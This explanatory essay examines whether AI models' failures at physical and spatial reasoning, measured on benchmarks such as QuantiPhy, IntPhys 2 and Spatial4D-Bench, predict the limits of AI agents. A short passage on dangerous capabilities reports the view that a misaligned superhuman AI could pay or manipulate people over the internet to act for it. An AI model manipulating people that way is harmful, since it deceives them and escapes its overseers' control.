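# Physical-reasoning failures as predictors of the limits of AI agents

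## What is being predicted, and from what

AI models often fail at physical judgements that people make without effort, such as how fast a ball is rolling or whether a cup is to the left or right of someone facing the camera. Some researchers use these failures to predict the limits of AI agents, arguing that a model that cannot follow a rolling ball will make little progress when it has to pursue a goal by itself in a messy world. How accurate the prediction is depends on the type of failure, the kind of work, and what connects the two.

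In a test called QuantiPhy, for example, a model watches a video a few seconds long, gets one real measurement, such as the diameter of a pool ball, and has to estimate another, such as the ball's speed. Models often got this badly wrong. *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reported the results in January, and its headline continues "And That's a Roadblock to Autonomy".

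The article itself is narrower than that, since it uses "autonomy" to mean household and factory robots, self-driving cars and security cameras. A kitchen robot, for example, has to crack an egg more gently than it cuts a squash, and wait for the mixer blade to stop before taking the bowl away. The article doesn't discuss models that book travel or repair software, though a reader who knows "autonomous AI" mainly in that form could easily come away with the larger claim. The kitchen examples also go beyond the test, which covers the size, speed and acceleration of objects moving from place to place but not force or rotation. In the paper behind the article, *QuantiPhy* (2025), by Li, Xiang and colleagues, the best model scored 53.1, close to the human participants' average of 55.6. The claim that physical reasoning is a roadblock to autonomy therefore needs more support than the test score.

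### The terms

Intuitive physics is the everyday ability to predict how objects behave without doing calculations. For example, people expect a glass pushed over the edge of a table to fall, and a ball that rolls behind the sofa to still be there. Spatial reasoning means working out where things are, how they are oriented and how they look from other viewpoints, and keeping track of this while moving. People use it when they swap left and right to give directions to someone walking towards them. QuantiPhy is a borderline test of intuitive physics because it requires numerical answers, which most people don't need in everyday life.

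Many of the failures come from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. An app that suggests dinner from a photo of the fridge could run on one. A robot policy instead turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", directly into robot movements. Engineers often build robot policies on top of vision-language models.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing actions and reacting to their results. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot that has to either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better choice depends on how hard the repair looks and how likely the engineer is to be in. An agent can also be a program without a body, such as one that finds a flight, pays for it and rebooks when the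 airline cancels.

The booking program lacks embodiment, which means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts on a physical world. A robot vacuum cleaner has such a body, and so does a figure that a program steers around a simulated kitchen. An open-ended environment is a setting where nobody has listed the useful actions or the obstacles in advance, such as a stranger's kitchen but not a chessboard. A company's tangled, twenty-year-old software is also open-ended, so an open-ended environment need not be physical.

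### Moravec's paradox

Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the result was a shock. The pure reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, but even the best programs for controlling a robot needed hours to locate a few blocks and lift them off a table. They often didn't manage it at all, and a six-month-old baby would have done far better. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon University had computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move the actual pieces was still complex and unreliable.

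Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, concluded that reasoning is "much easier than perceiving and acting". He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and we are not very good at it. Moravec's paradox is now the name for the general pattern that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa.

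Moravec's explanation for why the paradox feels like one is that we overlook skills everyone shares. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes this more precise: we judge how hard a task is by how far the best people are ahead of the typical person. Chess looks hard because grandmasters easily beat ordinary players, while picking up a cup looks easy because nearly everyone can do it. Our sense of difficulty therefore reflects differences between humans and tells us little about how much machinery a task needs.

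How shocking a machine's failure looks to us is poor evidence about what else it will get wrong. We would not trust an adult with a company's accounts if they did not expect a dropped glass to fall. Inferring other failures from a physical one works for people because they acquire skills in a fairly fixed order, with the physical ones early. Machines have no such order. The chess computers of 1991 played very well without anything resembling a toddler's grasp of objects.

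In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. He says researchers find neither kind interesting, so they look only at the remaining tasks and see a strong negative correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. He adds that people once cited computer vision as a standard example of a hard problem, until deep learning transformed it around 2012, and he warns against taking comfort from the supposed difficulty of robotics. This seems right as an objection to using the paradox to make forecasts, as Erdil does when he expects mathematics and software engineering to be automated before plumbing.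 It is a weaker objection to the modest lesson that a skill can be easy for us and still not be a foundation for a machine's other skills, because a few clear cases are enough to show that.

Human intuition also misleads us about what test results show. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A student may fail an exam on material she knows because she is nervous, or fail to solve a problem in her head that she can solve on paper. Language models can also perform below their competence. In one comparison of how people and models handle deeply nested sentences, only the people received instructions, training and feedback. When a later researcher gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better.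 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, concludes that a single test result, whether a pass or a fail, does not establish whether a system has the capacity being tested.

If an obstacle that keeps an agent from showing its competence on a test is also present on the job, the agent will do badly there too. For example, the ability to judge distances doesn't help a robot that can't use it while moving.

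### Three readings of a failure

A model that cannot say where a ball will roll, even in a fair test, might have no general working picture of the world. Marcus's June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* states this view most clearly. He defines a world model as a stable internal record of the things in some part of the world, which the system keeps up to date. His main example is chess. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in an actual game. He concludes that language models do not form proper world models "of anything", and he expects this to affect agents, legal writing and AI safety.

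If he is right, failures on different tasks should be correlated. A model that loses track of a ball should also lose track of a chess position, a small shop's stock and the state of a half-finished program, and long computer projects should fail in much the same way as physical ones. Training the model on thousands of ball videos would raise its score on ball tracking but not on the other tasks.

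A theorem lends this reading some support, and it also shows where the support runs out. Richens and colleagues describe an environment by its states and by the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. Their agent receives goals with up to n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. They prove that one can reconstruct every P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

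√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. A competent agent pursues the likelier branch, and its first move shows which one it is pursuing, so enough of these choices give a close estimate of an event's probability. For an event with a 50% chance and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the estimate is off by at most 10 percentage points when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and by at most 5 points at 201 steps. A system without an accurate model of an environment therefore cannot be reliably good at long goals there.

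The probabilities in the theorem describe only the environment in which the agent acts. An agent that works on files needs sound expectations about files, but the proof does not require it to know about pool balls. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise requires only that a world model capture the properties relevant to its purpose. An agent can remain ignorant of rare events even in its own environment, and one that only has to get the next step right needs no model at all. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment; *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption and extends the result to less general agents. To draw conclusions about software from a mistake about a ball, Marcus needs the further premise that a system has either one general model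 for everything or none worth the name. That is an empirical claim, and a physics quiz cannot establish it by itself. Marcus also wants explicit records that one could point to, while the model in the theorem may exist only implicitly in how the agent acts, and a quiz might never reveal it.

A failure could also matter because it reveals a bottleneck, a missing ability that causes failure however strong the other abilities are. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, split general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities and find that current models have a "jagged" profile, strong in some and very weak in others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up such scores, because a severe gap in an essential ability can hold back the whole system. It proposes a family of averages that penalize uneven scores. For nine abilities at 90% and one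 at 10%, the ordinary average is 82%, the geometric mean is 72% and the harmonic mean is 50%.

You can't tell from an average which tasks will suffer, though, because that depends on whether the task uses the weak ability. On the bottleneck reading, a model that misjudges distances should fail at loading a dishwasher but do fine at a tax return. It should also do better at the dishwasher once a depth sensor, a physics simulator or a human helper supplies the missing skill. Moravec's chess computers fit this reading well, since they needed only a keyboard and a person to move the pieces to play at grandmaster level.

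Failures in physical reasoning may only indicate how advanced a model is overall. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Physics scores may work the same way. In one family of models that Li and colleagues tested, the score rose from 29.0 to 38.8 to 46.0 as the models grew from 2 to 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models tend to be better at most other things too. If so, the score will predict success at many kinds of work across a mixed set of models, but not among models of the same general level. Teaching a model physics would not improve its other work, and the forecast would go out of date with the next generation of models. Even as an indicator of general level, the score is rough at best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, scored 22.8 on the same test,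 below the smallest member of that family.

These readings are compatible. Poor distance judgement may well be a bottleneck for a robot but only a marker for a program that writes code, so forecasters have to specify the kind of work they are making predictions about.

### Three kinds of work

In the Stanford article's case, the model acts through a robot, so a physical misjudgement affects the world directly, often with no time to correct it. But a robot can also fail because its grip is weak or its camera is poor, so a broken egg is not always evidence of faulty reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of their definition because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors".

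A model can also plan physical work for others to do. For example, it might write instructions for moving a piano down a staircase when the piano won't fit around the corner at the landing. The spatial error is the model's, but the people carrying the piano may notice it, and whether it does harm depends on how much they check. Computer tasks such as booking flights, keeping accounts and repairing software take place in environments with different rules. Gravity plays no part in them, and the main demand on spatial reasoning may be finding the right button on a screen.

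An AI's failure to reason about a ball predicts failures across all of these tasks only if it is a symptom of a broader weakness. If it is a bottleneck instead, it should limit the robot most, the plan for the piano movers less, and the accounts hardly at all.

Whether an AI system could be dangerous is a separate question from how well it would do in a kitchen. A dangerous capability is one that would let the system, or someone using it, cause very large harm, such as shutting down a country's electricity supply. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* holds that a superhuman intelligence with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection", because it could pay or manipulate people to act for it. On that view, a system that controls a robot badly could still be dangerous, and its ability to plan physical work for others matters more, since the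 people it hires would still need instructions that work. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that advanced physical AI brings risks of its own, which current technology and regulation do not sufficiently address. Both claims can be true, because a body may add risks even if an AI can be dangerous without one.

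## How the tests work and how models score

In most tests of physical reasoning, a model gets a picture or a short video and has to answer a question about it. The resulting score means little until we know what guessing would earn and how well people do. Getting 56% is poor on a yes-or-no test, where a coin gets 50%, but would be respectable where a guesser gets 5%. A rough way to compare tests is to work out how far a model has come from guessing towards human performance:

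share of the gap covered = (model's score − chance) / (human score − chance)

For example, a model that scores 60% on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25% and people get 95%, has covered half of the gap between guessing and human performance. This fraction is only as reliable as the human score. One of the tests below takes its human score from three volunteers, and another has no human score.

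### Possible and impossible videos

To test whether a five-month-old understands that a toy still exists when a screen hides it, psychologists show the baby possible and impossible events and time how long it looks, since babies tend to stare at what surprises them. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI models, using 1,416 computer-generated videos of about ten seconds each. The videos cover four principles that children grasp early: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other.

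The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, and carrying on as though the brick weren't there is impossible. Without the brick, the ball should carry on, and a sudden swerve is impossible. Every scene also hides something for a while, behind an obstacle or because the camera moves away, so the viewer has to remember what was there.

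The model classifies each video as plausible or implausible, so guessing scores 50%. Three people rated every video, and their majority verdict was right 96% of the time on the main set and 92% on a held-out set of 344 videos, whose answers Meta keeps private. The best models on the held-out set, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's V-JEPA 2, scored 56%, about 15% of the way from guessing to human performance. Gemini scored 64% on the easiest scenes, which contain plain colored shapes.

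These results date from mid-2025, and some of the gap comes from how badly the models of the time handled video. The Gemini models sampled only one image per second, so the clips had to be stretched to supply enough images. Most models did worse when they received more images, and rewording the question could change a score a lot. Models were also sensitive to differences that people barely notice, such as clouds drifting in the background. The human raters first watched ten normal videos to get used to the simulator, while the models got written instructions because they couldn't process ten videos at once.

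Models had similar results on other questions about video. *WorldBench* (2026) includes a set of text questions, and the best models from 2025 answered about 50% of them correctly, only slightly better than chance.

### How pairs block shortcuts

Bricks appear as often in IntPhys 2's possible videos as in its impossible ones, so a model can't tell the two apart just by detecting a brick. It has to follow what happens over time.

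MVPBench applies the same idea to questions about a wide range of videos. *Leaderboard*, which Meta's AI research lab FAIR runs for three of its own tests, describes pairs of clips that differ only minimally but have opposite correct answers to the same question. For example, one clip might show a hand putting a cup on a shelf, and the other a hand taking it down. A model that relies on what hands usually do with cups will give the same answer for both clips and get one right. If a model earns credit only for getting both right, this one scores zero, and random guessing on yes-or-no questions scores 25% instead of 50%. The leaderboard uses a reduced set of about 5,000 items.

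The third test on the leaderboard, CausalVQA, is about cause and effect in real-world scenes. Its held-out set has 793 pairs of questions, some about what will happen next and some about what would have happened if something had been different. A model can't answer the second kind by describing what is on the screen.

Pairs work less well when the answer is a number, because a speed has no opposite. A model can then score surprisingly well by knowing how fast such objects usually move.

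### Estimating size and speed

QuantiPhy, the test behind the Stanford article, has 3,355 questions about 569 videos. In the pool-ball question, the balls are 57.4 mm across, and the model has to give the orange ball's speed one second into the clip. Suppose a ball is 41 pixels wide on the screen. Each pixel then stands for 1.4 mm, so if the orange ball is moving at 500 pixels per second, its real speed is 70 cm per second. In general, a single scale factor γ turns measurements in the image into real ones:

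real size = γ × size in pixels, and real speed = γ × speed in pixels per second.

The same goes for acceleration. Other items are harder because the object moves towards or away from the camera, which changes how large it looks.

Li and colleagues give partial credit by checking each answer against ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and scoring it by the share it meets. An estimate that is 12% off meets eight of them and scores 80, while one that is off by half or more scores zero. Someone who was always off by 25 to 30% would score 50. The best model's score of 53.1 and the human score of 55.6 therefore both reflect fairly poor estimates, and matching people on this test doesn't show that a model can match them at catching a ball.

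Open numerical answers have no obvious chance level, so the best substitute is a model's score without the video. In this comparison, GPT-5.1 scored 56.1 with the video and 39.0 without it. Grok 4.1 lost only about three points without the video, and GPT-5 scored much higher without it (50.8) than with it (34.2). A good part of the score comes from prior knowledge, such as roughly how fast cars drive and how big a billiard ball is. In clips of falling objects, GPT-5.1 often gave a figure close to the textbook value for gravity even when the video showed something different.

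Li and colleagues also changed the measurement given in the question. A model that used it as a ruler would scale its answer up or down to match, but GPT-5.1's score fell to 15.4, and nearly every other model did badly too. Their answers stayed near everyday values. This test is harder to interpret than the one without the video, because the paper also criticizes GPT-5.1 for accepting that a car was 5,670 metres long and using that figure in its arithmetic. A sensible person would suspect a typing error, and it is hard to see how a model could both rely on the altered measurement and reject it as implausible.

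Telling models to work through the measurement step by step lowered most scores, because early errors in counting pixels carried through to the answer. GPT-5's score, however, rose to 53.7.

The team turned the test into a contest, QuantiPhy (2026), for the NeurIPS 2026 conference and has announced the winners. On the contest page, the best frontier model still scores more than two points lower than people. The page lists looser tolerances than the original test, up to 90%, so contest scores on that scale would not be comparable with the scores above.

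Results from a newer test suggest that video physics problems remain hard for models. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), published in November, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest of six models, with an average of 0.50 for correct answers. GPT-5.5 came first on the part that depends on measurement. Because the questions and scoring differ from QuantiPhy's, we can't use these results to measure how much models have improved since 2025.

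### Where will the ball end up?

Each drawing in the Visual Physics Comprehension Test shows a ball, several ramps and three buckets, and the model has to say which bucket the ball will fall into. The instructions include a reminder to consider gravity, the slope of each ramp and a slight bounce. According to *VPCT*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the test has 100 drawings, and three volunteers got every one right. Guessing gets about 33%.

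VPCT also appears in statistical studies of how benchmark scores correlate, so its precision matters. Because the test has only 100 drawings, a model that can solve 80% of such puzzles will usually score between 72% and 88% on one run. Epoch AI averages two or three runs for several models but has only one run for others, so small differences in rank mean little.

Billiards makes the same kind of prediction much harder. *BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 200 generated scenes for each of five time limits, from one to five seconds. Each picture shows seven numbered balls, with an arrow for the white ball's direction and a number for its speed. The model must predict which balls the white ball will hit, which cushions it will touch and where every ball will be when time is up. A position counts as correct if it is within one ball's radius of the true one.

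The instructions state that collisions lose no energy and that a ball with starting speed v rolls v²/(2μg) before it stops, where μ is the friction and g is gravity. The simulated table is very slippery (μ = 0.002), so a ball moving at half a metre per second would roll for more than six metres, bouncing off the cushions on the way. These conditions make the test closer to a geometry exercise than to intuitive physics. The paper says that most people can anticipate likely shots from one picture, but its authors collected no human scores. Few people could probably predict the positions of seven balls that precisely after five seconds of bouncing.

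GPT-5.5 came first in May 2026 with a weighted total of 74%, ahead of GPT-5.4-Pro with 72%. The best of the earlier models, GPT-5.2-Pro, got 62%. GPT-5.5 was especially good at naming cushions, getting exactly the right ones 90% of the time. Scores generally fell as the time limit grew, because small errors in the direction of a shot add up over several bounces.

GPT-5.4 averaged only 16% when predicting which balls the white ball would hit, while GPT-5.4-Pro, a version that reasons for longer before answering, averaged 78%. GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5 used about eight times as much text as the other models, most of it for reasoning. Anyone who had tested only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that it had no grasp of collisions, when its failure was largely due to how it was run.

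Wang and colleagues attribute some of the errors to "stasis bias", a tendency to predict that nothing will happen when the outcome is hard to work out. This bias can't fully explain GPT-5.4's score of 16%. Collisions occur in roughly half of the scenes, so a model that always answered "no collision" should score much higher, unless the score counts only the collisions that actually happen.

The high scores for final positions may also overstate how well models predict motion. In a scene without collisions, six of the seven balls never move, so a model can copy their positions from the picture. If each ball is scored separately, copying alone would score 86% on that scene. GPT-5.4 got 81% of positions right at one second but only 26% on the collision question, which is consistent with reading the picture well but doing little prediction.

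### Maps, viewpoints and memory

The SPACE test drew the most attention to AI models' weakness in spatial reasoning. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues at Apple (2025) concluded "Not yet". For the test, they adapted 15 tasks from research on human and animal cognition. In one, the model sees a picture of scattered objects and has to pick, from four options, the direction of the apple for someone standing next to the bat and facing the book. In others, it watches a video of a walk through a building and has to point to a landmark, choose the correct map or find a shortcut.

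Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice tasks, and people scored 80% or more on most of them. GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, scored 27% on the task with the bat and the book, where people scored 80%. Given a video of a walk, it chose the right map 33% of the time, while people did so 97% of the time. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, but the models it tested are now at least two years old, so the near-chance scores are mainly of historical interest.

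VSI-Bench, from December 2024, applied these questions to scans of real rooms. Its 5,156 questions cover eight tasks, such as estimating the size of a room, counting the chairs in it or recalling the order in which objects appeared. Some answers are numbers and others are multiple choice, so no single chance level applies. By the start of 2026, Qwen3-VL-30B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, averaged 60% across the eight tasks.

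That figure comes from *Spatial4D-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces its own, much larger test of 39,305 questions in 18 tasks. GPT-5 was the highest-scoring model, with an average of 61, against 78 for people. The human score is a demanding comparison because it is the highest among several evaluators who answered a sample of 1,000 questions. That sample has only about 55 questions per task, so the human scores for single tasks are rough.

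Results vary widely by task. The best models beat the best human at estimating the size of objects (80 to 75) and rooms (67 to 55), and tied at counting objects. Some human counting errors came from blurry, shaky videos, and others from differing definitions, since the answer key treats a nightstand as a table and a human evaluator may not. GPT-5 scored within three points of people at judging which of several objects is closest. But on questions about how the camera had moved or turned, it scored 59% and people scored 95%.

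Planning a route through several rooms was the hardest task. The model has to fill in several missing turns in a set of directions, so a random answer is right only 5% of the time. GPT-5 got 33% and people got 92%. VSI-Bench also has a route task, but within a single room. Qwen3-VL-30B got 42% on that task and 12% on the multi-room one. It did slightly better on the multi-room task without the video (14%), so the video apparently didn't help.

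Accuracy on memory questions also falls with longer videos. After a five-minute video, the same Qwen model correctly answered 54% of questions about where things were, compared with 43% after a ten- or thirty-minute one. The paper attributes the drop to sampling. The model received a fixed number of images per video, so more happened between images in longer videos. An agent that stored its own notes as it watched might not have this problem.

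Removing the video from Spatial4D-Bench shows how much general knowledge contributes to the scores, as it did for QuantiPhy. Qwen's average fell from 53 to 30. It still scored 48 on object size, down from 80, presumably because it had learned the usual sizes of objects such as fridges. Its score for counting objects fell from 68 to 1 because it answered "0" every time.

All of these tests need someone to work out the right answers in advance, which is difficult when an agent moves around by itself. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking whether an agent's answers agree with each other. If an agent says that the door is east of the table and the table is east of the sofa, it must not also say that the door is west of the sofa. Other rules come from geometry, such as the rule that the direct distance between two points can't be longer than a detour through a third.

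Six agents running on leading models scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on average, compared with 0.96 for people. They did worst on directions, scoring below 0.38, while most scores for distances and sizes were above 0.5. The method would miss an agent that always swapped east and west, because that agent would still be perfectly consistent. It does detect errors that a successful run can hide. In one example from the paper, an agent judges a 2-metre doorway to be 1.8 metres high and still gets through, because the agent is only 1.7 metres tall.

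These results suggest that spatial reasoning has improved considerably but unevenly since SPACE. In 2024, the best models closed about 5% of the gap between random guessing and human performance on tasks that required taking another viewpoint. GPT-5 closed about half of the gap on the questions about the camera's movement. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, and the next test may give a different number.

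### Not seeing and not understanding

A model that picks the wrong bucket in VPCT may not understand how balls roll, or it may have missed the gap between two ramps, in which case its physical reasoning could be fine. People rarely miss such details in a simple drawing, so we tend to take a wrong answer as a failure of understanding.

Some models have trouble seeing. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills on which people score nearly 100%. The best model scored 20.5% on counting blocks in a 3D stack. Gemini scored 83% on tracing lines through their crossings, but most other models got nothing right. A model that can't follow a line through a crossing will also fail to follow a ball's path, however much it knows about gravity.

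One way to separate the two causes is to give the model the same problem as text. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did this for nearly all their tasks, replacing pictures with grids of letters and numbers. In one task, the model has to combine two grids of colored dots according to simple rules. GPT-4o got 41% with pictures and 94% with text, so it could follow the rules but often misread the dots. In a maze task, it found the way out of 10% of the mazes as pictures and only 22% as text, so most of its failures there didn't come from misreading the picture. An average score would count both kinds of failure equally, but better image reading should help mainly with the first.

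In *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (October 2025), Bagdonaviciute and Vineet used video to look for the same distinction. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. In a typical clip, a cone rolls towards a wall, and the model has to say whether the cone will reach a mat on the other side, which it will if the wall has a hole in it.

For 2,110 videos, the models also answered five smaller questions. Three tested whether the model could see what mattered in the scene, which was the moving object, the goal and the thing that affects the path, such as a hole. The other two were about physics, and covered how the object would move and how the things in the scene related to each other. Most models did better on the questions about seeing. If a model uses what it sees, it should get the main question right more often when it gets the smaller ones right.

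The link was weak. GPT-4o was right on 56.0% of the videos where it had seen everything correctly and on 54.4% of the others. Getting both physics questions right made a similarly small difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the smaller models, was slightly less accurate on the main question when it had the physics right. The authors conclude that models sometimes reach the right answer for the wrong reasons.

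Much of this could be guessing, however. The main question has two possible answers, and GPT-4o chose the right one about 55% of the time. A model that knew the answer for 10 videos out of 100 and guessed on the other 90 would also score about 55%, with 45 of its right answers due to luck. Results on the smaller questions could not predict such a model's main answers very well. o1 is the exception, and its results support this explanation. It got 60% when it passed both physics questions and 49% when it didn't, so the physics seems to have mattered in its case. The study shows that we can learn very little from a score near chance, including about what the model is missing. It would be worth repeating with models that score well above chance, where a weak link between the smaller questions and the main one would be much more surprising.

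### Models that predict or generate video

Some video models, such as Meta's V-JEPA, don't answer questions. V-JEPA learns by predicting an abstract summary of the hidden parts of a video rather than every pixel. Researchers can show it new videos, treat its prediction error as surprise, and compare the error for possible and impossible events, much as psychologists compare babies' reactions.

On the original IntPhys test, which has simple scenes, V-JEPA reached 98% by this measure. That looked like strong evidence that a model can learn basic physics just by watching. On IntPhys 2 it got 54%, close to guessing, and its successor V-JEPA 2 got 58%. Bordes and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason for the lower scores, because objects in the new videos stay hidden longer.

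In May 2026, three MIT researchers raised a more basic objection in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026). An object that suddenly jumps across the screen breaks the laws of physics but also moves unlike anything in an ordinary video, so V-JEPA might be reacting only to the odd movement. To separate these explanations, they flipped existing test videos left to right, flipped them upside down or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the statistics of the movement. A ball still falls normally in a mirrored video, but it falls towards the ceiling in an upside-down one.

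The results depended on the test videos. With videos from GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise scores rose for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirrored ones, as expected of a model that had learned about gravity and momentum. With videos from IntPhys, the pattern was the opposite. This doesn't prove that V-JEPA learned no physics, and movement statistics alone can't easily explain the GRASP result. But a general understanding of gravity should carry over from one set of videos to another, so the 98% was weaker evidence than it seemed.

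Video generators can produce footage that looks convincing but is physically wrong. Physics-IQ compares their output with real footage of solid objects, fluids, light, magnetism and heat. Spotting such errors is a separate skill. Spatial4D-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, includes questions about AI-generated clips that break physical laws. People got 67% of these questions right, the best model got 42%, and guessing would get 25%.

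### Where the gap to people is closing

The table lists the main kinds of failure with the best score for each. Every model in it now has a stronger successor, so the table probably understates what current AI can do. Scores are percentages, except for QuantiPhy and the estimates of object size, where answers earn partial credit.

| Failure type | Test | Chance | People | Best model | Is the gap closing? |
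|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: losing track of hidden objects | IntPhys 2 (held-out videos), Bordes and colleagues | 50 | 92 | 56 (V-JEPA 2, 2025) | Closed on the older, simpler IntPhys; little sign of it here |
| Collision and motion | BilliardPhys-Bench, Wang and colleagues | No single level | Not measured | 74 (GPT-5.5, 2026) | Scores are rising quickly, but the distance to people is unknown |
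| Quantities: speed, size and acceleration | QuantiPhy, Li and colleagues | None | 56 | 53 (GPT-5.1, 2025) | Nearly closed, with much help from memorized knowledge |
| Quantities: size of objects | Spatial4D-Bench, Wang and colleagues | None | 75 | 80 (Qwen3-VL-30B, 2025) | Closed, also with help from memorized knowledge |
| Viewpoint: how the camera moved | Spatial4D-Bench, Wang and colleagues | 25 | 95 | 59 (GPT-5, 2025) | Probably, judging by the near-chance viewpoint scores of 2024 |
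| Spatial memory: where things were | Spatial4D-Bench, Wang and colleagues | 25 | 73 | 59 (GPT-5, 2025) | Fairly small already, but scores fall as videos get longer |
| Spatial memory: routes through several rooms | Spatial4D-Bench, Wang and colleagues | 5 | 92 | 33 (GPT-5, 2025) | Still wide |

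## What a benchmark score can predict

VPCT, the test with the ball and the three buckets, can help to forecast how well models will do office work only if the models that do well at one also tend to do well at the other. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. For benchmarks, researchers often compare the order of the models rather than their raw scores. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are exactly opposite. Around 0, the order on one test is no guide to the order on the other. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and n is the number of models,

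rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank first to fifth on VPCT, and on a test of office work the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models are each one place off, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between more than a dozen benchmarks, which it sorted into math, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that the better of two models on one test also does better on the other about 75% of the time. At 0.79 this rises to about 80%, so whether the two tests cover the same subject makes little difference. The correlation between any two particular benchmarks is less reliable than these medians,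 because they may have as few as five models in common. If five models were ranked at random on both, the correlation would be 0.8 or higher about one time in 15.

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance on something other than the test, such as a year of bookkeeping. Correlations between benchmarks are only a step towards that. Construct validity is a separate matter, and concerns whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users don't care about a model's score on a particular math benchmark. They care whether it can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes. A test can predict well without measuring the right thing, as shoe size does for children's reading. Developers of benchmarks often leave the matter open. *Measuring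 what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, according to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

### Why scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that general intelligence contributes to performance on all of them. AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, and the general factor is the single dimension that describes this pattern.

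Researchers often look for it with principal component analysis. With two tests, a chart can show each model as a dot, with its math score on the horizontal axis and its coding score on the vertical axis. If the scores correlate, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its two scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining differences between models, such as being better at coding than at math. The method works the same way for forty tests.

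Each component accounts for a share of the variance, a measure of how much the models differ. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If two tests have a correlation of 0.7, a single combined score can capture 85% of the variation in their results. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one such score captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five well-known tests of knowledge, math, science and coding. In tests of people, the figure is typically 40 to 60%. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern from the claim that a single ability causes it. A combined score can summarize results without causing them, as a stock-market index does with share prices.

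The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the general factor into a number for each model. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it combines 41 benchmarks, so that one can compare models even if they took different tests. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but different slopes. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not a model's size or release date.

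The index can also reveal special strengths. Epoch AI calculates separate versions for software, math and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a math index of 160 and a general index of 155. The model's math scores are as expected for a model at 160, but its other scores are lower.

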